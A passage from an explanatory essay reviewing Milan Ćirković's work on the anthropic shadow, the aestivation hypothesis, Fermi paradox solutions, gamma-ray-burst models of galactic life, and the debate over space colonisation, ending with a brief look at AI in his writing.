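β appears only in the last factor, which does not contain α. The paper assumes that all values of α and β are equally likely to begin with. Once you have counted k disasters, how deadly they are then makes no difference to your estimate of how often they happen. What is left is the ordinary formula for a biased coin.

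Ćirković and colleagues could answer that a coin-tosser might have seen any result, whereas we could only have seen our own survival. Likewise, a fishing net with six-inch holes catches no small fish, however many are in the pond. Thomas responds with a Martian called Jill, whose own planet is safe. She could have watched the Earth die, but she sees it survive with few eruptions and reasonably concludes that eruptions there are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions as she does, so they should conclude the same.

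The shadow might still have some force in a very large universe. If millions of planets face the same hazard, life will survive on some of them even at the higher rate, so some observers will have a long and lucky history behind them at either rate. The first row of the table is then not evidence about the rate, and only the second row counts. The self-indication assumption would make the first row count again, since a lower rate means more surviving planets and therefore more observers. But Bostrom and Ćirković had rejected that assumption in 2003, so they could use this defence. The 2010 paper briefly describes a hypothetical set of Earth-like planets but does not spell out the argument.

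Thomas would reject the starting point. He thinks we should rely on known chances in the usual way, and that our answer to a question about a coin should not depend on how many people will exist if it lands heads. The economist Philip Trammell discussed an example with several planets on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted the result but did not think "anthropic shadow" was the right name for it. This looks like the same disagreement people have over the doomsday argument, and anyone who wants to correct a volcano estimate by a factor of 5.5 would have to settle it first.

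The dispute hardly matters in some cases, such as vacuum decay. There, Ćirković and colleagues preferred a method that Max Tegmark and Bostrom had published in 2005. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. By Thomas's account, this puts the average time between disasters at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95 per cent confidence. The simple method, which uses only the universe's age of 13.7 billion years, gives at least 4.5 billion. Both estimates put the risk below one in a billion per year.

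Researchers still use the idea. *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), by Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, estimates that the shadow could shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred. It also raises the concern that even minor human activity might trigger a long-overdue catastrophe. Sandberg's history, published the same year as Thomas's paper, still describes the shadow as an important potential bias.

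### Waiting for the cold

In 2002 Ćirković argued against delay in settling space. In 2017 he co-wrote *That is not dead which can eternal lie* with Sandberg and the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong. The paper, whose title is a line from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, explains why an advanced civilisation might gather matter early and then leave it unused. Its "aestivation hypothesis", from the word for sleeping through a hot summer, is that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to cool.

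The physics starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. A computer can in principle avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, so that no step destroys information, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The background radiation of space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature falls exponentially as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the cosmological constant. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that point, could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe could now.

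Achieving the full gain would be extremely slow. Near the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues thought 10⁻⁸ kelvin was more realistic, a temperature the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. By the same formula, the gain would then be about 270 million-fold, which would still justify waiting.

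To explain the silence, the hypothesis also needs civilisations much older than ours that can spread widely, hold their territory and agree on a plan, which one impatient group could spoil. The paper suggests that sleepers would leave machines on guard, perhaps to stop newcomers from launching self-replicating probes. It also predicts that sleepers should try to prevent large losses of the matter they plan to use, which astronomers can test. Nobody has seen galaxies being steered away from collisions or superclusters being pulled together, so any sleepers nearby must care little about saving dark matter or about keeping distant regions in contact.

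In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) objected that a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting now. Hanson was an FHI associate, and Charles Bennett did early work on reversible computing that the original paper cites.

They argue that the waste heat does not have to go into the sky. An engine running between a hot rock and a cold one can power the erasing of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold rock, until both reach the same temperature. Erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of order, whatever the background temperature. The civilisation keeps the energy and can still release it into a colder sky later. The universe is now full of such temperature differences, including the one between every star and the cold space around it.

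Waiting pays only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. If it then has a store at temperature T_R with heat capacity C, and the sky is at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is:

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

The second bracket is about 94 when the sky is a hundred times colder than the store, and about 992 when it is a thousand times colder. A civilisation that uses each small drop in temperature as it comes gets almost nothing after the first round, because the yield from a small drop shrinks with the square of the drop. Even at this stage, it could put off waiting for a while by trapping some background radiation in a container and using that as a fresh store.

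Sandberg and colleagues had noted that bits could be erased by using up something other than energy, but thought that a supply of it would take work to make unless nature provided one. Bennett and colleagues replied, in effect, that nature already provides one. Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of his argument was fair, but they had to build their own model because the original paper did not give one in enough detail. Bennett's group also warned that the real background radiation may not behave like an endless heat sink, which could undermine both sides' conclusions.

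The hypothesis has a serious problem as an explanation for the absence of aliens. Old civilisations might still want to seize matter early, but they would have no thermodynamic reason to stay quiet while there are stars to use.

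## What do the books and papers say about life and intelligence in the Galaxy?

Ćirković's preferred explanation for the absence of aliens is that gamma-ray bursts repeatedly set life back across the Galaxy, so no one elsewhere has had much longer to develop than we have. He used the same explanation against Bostrom in 2003. It is attractive mainly because astronomers and geologists can test parts of it. The computer models he built with colleagues to support it are less convincing, because their results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

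### A Galaxy with time to spare

In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) builds the paradox from the premises that there are no aliens in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of how long one civilisation would need to spread through the Galaxy, in person or with self-copying probes, range from 1 million to 100 million years, much less than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

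The astronomer Charles Lineweaver made the puzzle harder by calculating that Earth-like planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of about 6.4 billion years. A typical one is therefore 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, give or take 0.7 billion. That difference is nineteen times the longest estimate of the time needed to settle the Galaxy.

We could notice aliens without a visit from them, but astronomers see no giant engineering works such as Dyson spheres, which are swarms of structures that would catch most of a star's light. Ćirković compares this absence to Olbers' paradox, the old question of why the night sky is dark if the universe is full of stars. That paradox rested on a hidden and false assumption that the stars have been shining forever.

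He lists five assumptions behind Fermi's paradox:

- **Realism:** what we observe is roughly what is there.
- **Naturalism:** life and intelligence have natural causes.
- **Copernicanism:** there is nothing special about the Earth or about us.
- **Gradualism:** the processes we see today also shaped the past, at similar rates.
- **Non-exclusivity:** one cause acting everywhere is a better explanation than many separate causes that happen to agree.

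Nuclear war does badly on the last of these, because it would have to destroy every civilisation, on planets that have no contact with one another.

### Four kinds of answer

Ćirković sorts the proposed solutions to Fermi's paradox by the assumption they reject. His 2009 review has three main classes and a few solutions that fit none of them. His book *The Great Silence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) sorts 36 hypotheses into four classes. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick lists all 36 in his 2019 review of the book, also titled *The Great Silence*.

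| Class | Where is everybody? | Assumption it gives up | Hypotheses in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Here, but hidden or unrecognised | Realism | 13, including the "zoo" and the computer simulation |
| Rare Earth | They do not exist | Copernicanism | 5, including the early Great Filter |
| Neocatastrophic | Something has stopped them so far | Gradualism | 10, including self-destruction and deadly probes |
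| Logistic | Spreading widely is too costly or pointless | Mostly non-exclusivity | 8, including life on the Galaxy's rim |

In 2009 Ćirković thought gradualism was by far the easiest assumption to give up. Geologists had already abandoned much of it after 1980, when evidence appeared that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. He found most solipsist ideas impossible to test.

He argued at greater length against the Rare Earth hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee put forward in 2000. They argued that microbes are common but complex life needs an unlikely combination of conditions, such as a large moon and a planet like Jupiter to deflect comets. Ćirković cited simulations in which such a planet often increases the number of impacts. He also made the philosophical objection that if intelligence is a natural accident with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, a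 creationist can reply that a miracle is more likely, since nobody can be that certain that miracles do not happen.

The objection about miracles is weaker than it looks, because even a very rare accident happens somewhere in a large enough universe, and observers will exist only where it does. Ćirković relied on the same kind of selection effect in his work on the anthropic shadow.

By 2018 his preferences were less clear. He graded each hypothesis from A to F and failed nine. He gave the only A-minus to the "Gaian Window", a Rare Earth hypothesis in which few Earth-like planets ever develop a stable balance between life and its environment.

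Broderick called the grades "rather subjective" and the argument dense, but thought it a "marvelous book". The astronomer Jason Wright (2018), in a review for *Origins of Life and Evolution of Biospheres*, praised its scholarship and its careful sorting of ideas. He also found that the book takes two doubtful claims almost for granted: that some ancient civilisations would by now have grown until their industry dominated the Galaxy's energy output, and that we could hardly have missed them.

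Wright offered two solutions of his own, that nearly complete Dyson spheres may be rare for practical reasons and that we have barely begun to look. He also wanted more engagement with the social sciences. His point about searching is hard for Ćirković to dispute, because Ćirković likes to quote the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's remark that nobody has found extraterrestrial civilisations because nobody has really searched for them.

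In his earlier book, *The Astrobiological Landscape* (2012), Ćirković argued that astrobiology is a fragmented field that could become a single science, with SETI as part of it, if its practitioners worked more closely with cosmologists and philosophers. He dismissed the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, as "a rough and trivial rule of thumb". The biologist Laura Kelly, who reviewed the book for the Astrobiology Society in 2014, found it excellent and enlightening. But she warned that biologists without a background in cosmology would struggle with some of the arguments, because Ćirković describes many of the works he cites only briefly or not at all.

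### Explosions that reset the clock

The explanation Ćirković developed most fully came from the astrophysicist James Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, turned it into a numerical model. Branislav Vukotić is a colleague at the Belgrade Observatory. The argument goes like this:

1. A gamma-ray burst could kill complex life across much of the Galaxy. One estimate put the lethal distance at 14 kiloparsecs, about 46,000 light years.
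2. On the planets it hits, evolution towards intelligence has to start again from an earlier stage. The radiation crosses the Galaxy in tens of thousands of years, so by evolutionary standards these setbacks are simultaneous.
3. Bursts become rarer as the Galaxy ages.
4. Eventually the quiet intervals are long enough for intelligence to evolve. Many planets reach this stage in the same period, and their inhabitants learn to protect themselves before the next burst.
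5. Within perhaps 100 million years, the Galaxy goes from almost no complex life to being full of it.

Annis compared the last step to a phase transition, like water turning to ice. On this view, aliens have not arrived because they have not had time. We should not be surprised to live in such a brief period either, because nobody existed to ask Fermi's question before it and the answer will be obvious afterwards.

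Ćirković found it ironic that a theory about mass death should encourage people who search for aliens, and he made this the theme of an earlier paper, *Cosmic Irony*. The theory is encouraging because, if it is right, many civilisations at roughly our own stage should exist now.

The 2008 simulation covered a billion stars over 10 billion years. Bursts arrived at random, at a rate that fell with time:

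ν(t) = ν₀ exp(−t / 5 billion years)

Each planet received a random time for evolving intelligence, between 100 million and 100 billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Each burst reset a planet's clock with probability Q. By the end, the rate of bursts had fallen to about a seventh of its starting value.

Intelligence appeared gradually when Q was low, but when Q was high it appeared in steps, on many planets at once, and hardly any of those planets were much older than the Earth. The Earth's age was also close to the most likely age in the model, although Ćirković and Vukotić had not used it as an input.

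The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. With that spread of evolutionary times, two planets in three would produce intelligence if they had 10 billion undisturbed years, so the model assumes that intelligence is common. Each burst also has to affect nearly every planet. If each one spared one planet in ten, one in 100,000 would escape all of the first five, or 10,000 in a billion. A single old civilisation among them would bring the paradox back. In 2009 Ćirković accepted that such pockets of spared planets could survive.

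The Earth's history is another difficulty for the model. In a later paper Ćirković and Vukotić noted that even the worst extinctions since the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals spread about 540 million years ago, never returned life to its earlier state. So any complete reset that included the Earth happened at least that long ago. A planet where evolution then ran 20 per cent faster would be about 100 million years ahead of us, which is enough time to settle the Galaxy, so the model needs evolution to run at more similar speeds on different planets.

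Ćirković and Vukotić did say what would count against them:

- traces of a civilisation much older than ours, or signals from another galaxy
- a wide spread of ages among any civilisations we discover
- a risk of extinction on Earth that has not fallen over time
- a lack of simple life elsewhere
- no match between extinctions on Earth and bursts of radiation, which might have left marks on the Moon

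The last is the best test. Supporters of the Rare Earth hypothesis also expect plenty of microbes and no ancient civilisations, so finding this would settle little. Researchers also disagree about how far a gamma-ray burst's lethal effects reach, and one 2008 study found much smaller danger zones. Ćirković and Vukotić replied that gamma-ray bursts stand in for any disaster on this scale, which protects the theory but makes it harder to refute.

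### Putting the Galaxy on a grid

The 2008 model did not include the positions of planets. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012) added position in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata* by dividing a ring of the Galaxy, between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre, into a grid. Each cell contained no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilisation, and its state could change at random every million years. The probabilities depended on the cell's current state, its neighbours and events affecting the whole Galaxy.

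They based the evolutionary times loosely on the Earth: 1 billion years for life to begin, 3 billion for it to become complex and 600 million more for a civilisation to arise. A civilisation lasted about 20 million years before collapsing back to simple life, and needed about 110 million to colonise a neighbouring cell. They drew their guesses about collapse partly from *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

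In an average of ten runs, simple life was the most common state at late times, and civilisations filled only a small part of the ring. About half the sites inside large groups of civilised cells were unoccupied, so we might live in one of these gaps.

This answer differs from the one in 2008. In the grid model, civilisations appear in significant numbers about 3 billion years ago, so they are not all young. They stay scarce because they collapse quickly and spread slowly. At one 10-parsec cell every 110 million years, they would take about 44 billion years to cross the ring. The paradox assumes that a civilisation could settle the whole Galaxy in at most 100 million years. Vukotić and Ćirković called their colonisation rates conservative. They also admitted that living in a gap does not explain why we see no large engineering works from a distance.

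In *Advanced aspects of Galactic habitability* (2019), Đošović, Vukotić and Ćirković tried a huge range of values for the unknown rates. They left out the map and followed 1,000 sites in steps of 10,000 years, with typical times for colonisation and for catastrophe anywhere from 10,000 to 10 billion years. They ran each of the 14,641 combinations 100 times. Catastrophes predominated in most of them, but civilisations did better once both times exceeded about 100 million years. Trying a range is more honest than choosing one value, but it also shows how little we can learn from the models about the real Galaxy until somebody narrows that range.

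### Carter's argument

In 1983 Brandon Carter, who also thought of the doomsday argument, argued that intelligence must be rare. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and intelligence took about half that time to appear on Earth. If the two timescales are unrelated, it would be a strange coincidence for them to be so close.

If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, it should have appeared on Earth long ago. So it probably takes far longer than a star's lifetime, and on most planets the star dies first. On the few planets where intelligence evolves in time, observers find that it took roughly as long as their star's lifetime.

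In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) rejected the idea that there are two fixed, independent timescales. They argued that the evolution of intelligence depends on how long a planet goes without a disaster, and that these quiet intervals grow longer as the Galaxy ages. While disasters are frequent, intelligence has no time to evolve. It first appears when the intervals have grown to about the length it needs, so the match between the two times is not a coincidence. They wrote that the Earth may be "rare in time, not in space".

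They also denied that evolution progresses steadily towards intelligence. Nobody would claim that a particular shape of spiral shell becomes more likely over time, and they saw no reason to treat intelligence differently.

This weakens Carter's argument, since disasters that strike many planets at once would make their histories depend on one another. It does not show that intelligence is common, and Ćirković and his colleagues said they were not trying to show that. Their simulation of a million planets could not have done so, because it drew evolutionary times from 100 million to 10¹⁶ years, again with every factor of ten equally likely. That assumption lets about a quarter of undisturbed planets produce intelligence within 12 billion years, whereas Carter argued that the usual time is probably much longer.

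### Civilisations that stay small

Ćirković also explored the possibility that advanced civilisations do not want to fill the Galaxy. In *Galactic gradients, postbiological evolution and the apparent failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury (2006) proposed that they move to its outer edge. Space gets colder away from the centre, and computing takes less energy in colder surroundings. The later aestivation hypothesis rests on the same principle. Civilisations of machines or uploaded minds would therefore drift outwards until matter became too scarce to build with, and searchers who concentrate on Earth-like planets would be looking in the wrong place.

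In "Against the Empire" (2008), Ćirković extended the idea, arguing that advanced societies are more likely to make better use of the resources they have than to seize more, and so to resemble compact city-states rather than empires. In the 2009 review he added that they would not have to leave when their star died. Fusion releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass as energy, and the gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times as much.

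The proposal has a weakness by his own standards, because one expansionist civilisation would be enough to undermine it. It also fits poorly with his other work. If civilisations do not normally expand, an empty Galaxy is much less of a paradox, and step five of the phase-transition model no longer follows.

He was harder on a solution from Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002). In the novel, intelligence is an adaptation like any other, useful only while conditions favour it. Over millions of years, species that once built starships adapt directly to their surroundings and lose the need for technology, and eventually the ability to use it. Ćirković took this idea seriously enough to write an essay on it, but *Adaptationism fails to resolve Fermi's paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) called it "quite unlikely". He later summarised the problems by saying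 that there is no reason for natural selection to keep governing beings who can redesign themselves, and that even extinct builders should have left something for us to see.

### Does settling space make humanity safer?

Ćirković and Vukotić ended the 2008 paper by arguing that settling space should be among "the foremost priorities in humanity's global policy-making", because a species confined to the Earth has practically no chance of surviving for millions of years.

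In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, the philosopher Torres (2018) concluded that settling space could make annihilation more likely. Torres made the argument at greater length in the journal *Futures* the same year. As people spread out, they would evolve into many species with different values and powerful weapons. No central government could keep order across such distances, and no group could be sure of the others' intentions, so each would have a reason to strike first. Because the result might be vast suffering as well as extinction, Torres thought that the longer humanity waits to colonize space, the better.

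Ćirković replied in *Futures* with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He agreed that any plan for the future should account for the risk of enormous suffering, but called Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. He thought it mixed up different scenarios and neglected what might happen once intelligence is no longer biological. He also warned that an argument against diversity in space comes close to an argument against diversity in general, and so could appeal to totalitarians. He thought the greater danger was that people would believe the sceptics and put off a flourishing future.

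The worry about totalitarianism is fair, but it does not show that the wars would not happen. The two were also concerned with different dangers. Settling other worlds protects against an asteroid or a supervolcano, but much less against an enemy who can reach those worlds too. Natural disasters large enough to end humanity are rare, so Ćirković's case for leaving eventually is compatible with waiting a few centuries, though not forever, to see whether distant settlements could keep the peace.

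He returned to the subject in *The nutshell kings* (2022), comparing the critics to somebody telling early humans never to leave the Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. The comparison is imperfect, because early humans had no weapons that could destroy everyone they left behind.

### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence appears in most of this work as a guess about what advanced aliens are like. In 2008 Ćirković and Vukotić thought it likely that most observers in advanced civilisations would no longer be biological. In 2009 Ćirković wrote that the civilisations on the Galaxy's rim would most likely consist of intelligent machines or uploaded minds.

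In the same 2009 review, he expected the misuse of AI, already on his 2004 list of risks, to become one of the ways a civilisation might soon be able to destroy itself. He also discussed the "technological Singularity", a sudden change driven by runaway technology, as a possible reason why older civilisations are invisible. He found the idea too vague to judge whether it solves Fermi's paradox, but thought it obviously important for anyone studying the future.

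In 2012 Ćirković and Vukotić wrote that if machines usually succeed biological species, many of the concerns behind older models of alien expansion become obsolete. In his reply to Torres, published in January 2019, Ćirković treated the neglect of such successors as a serious fault. The 2019 model he developed with Vukotić and Đošović nevertheless left them out to keep its assumptions conservative.
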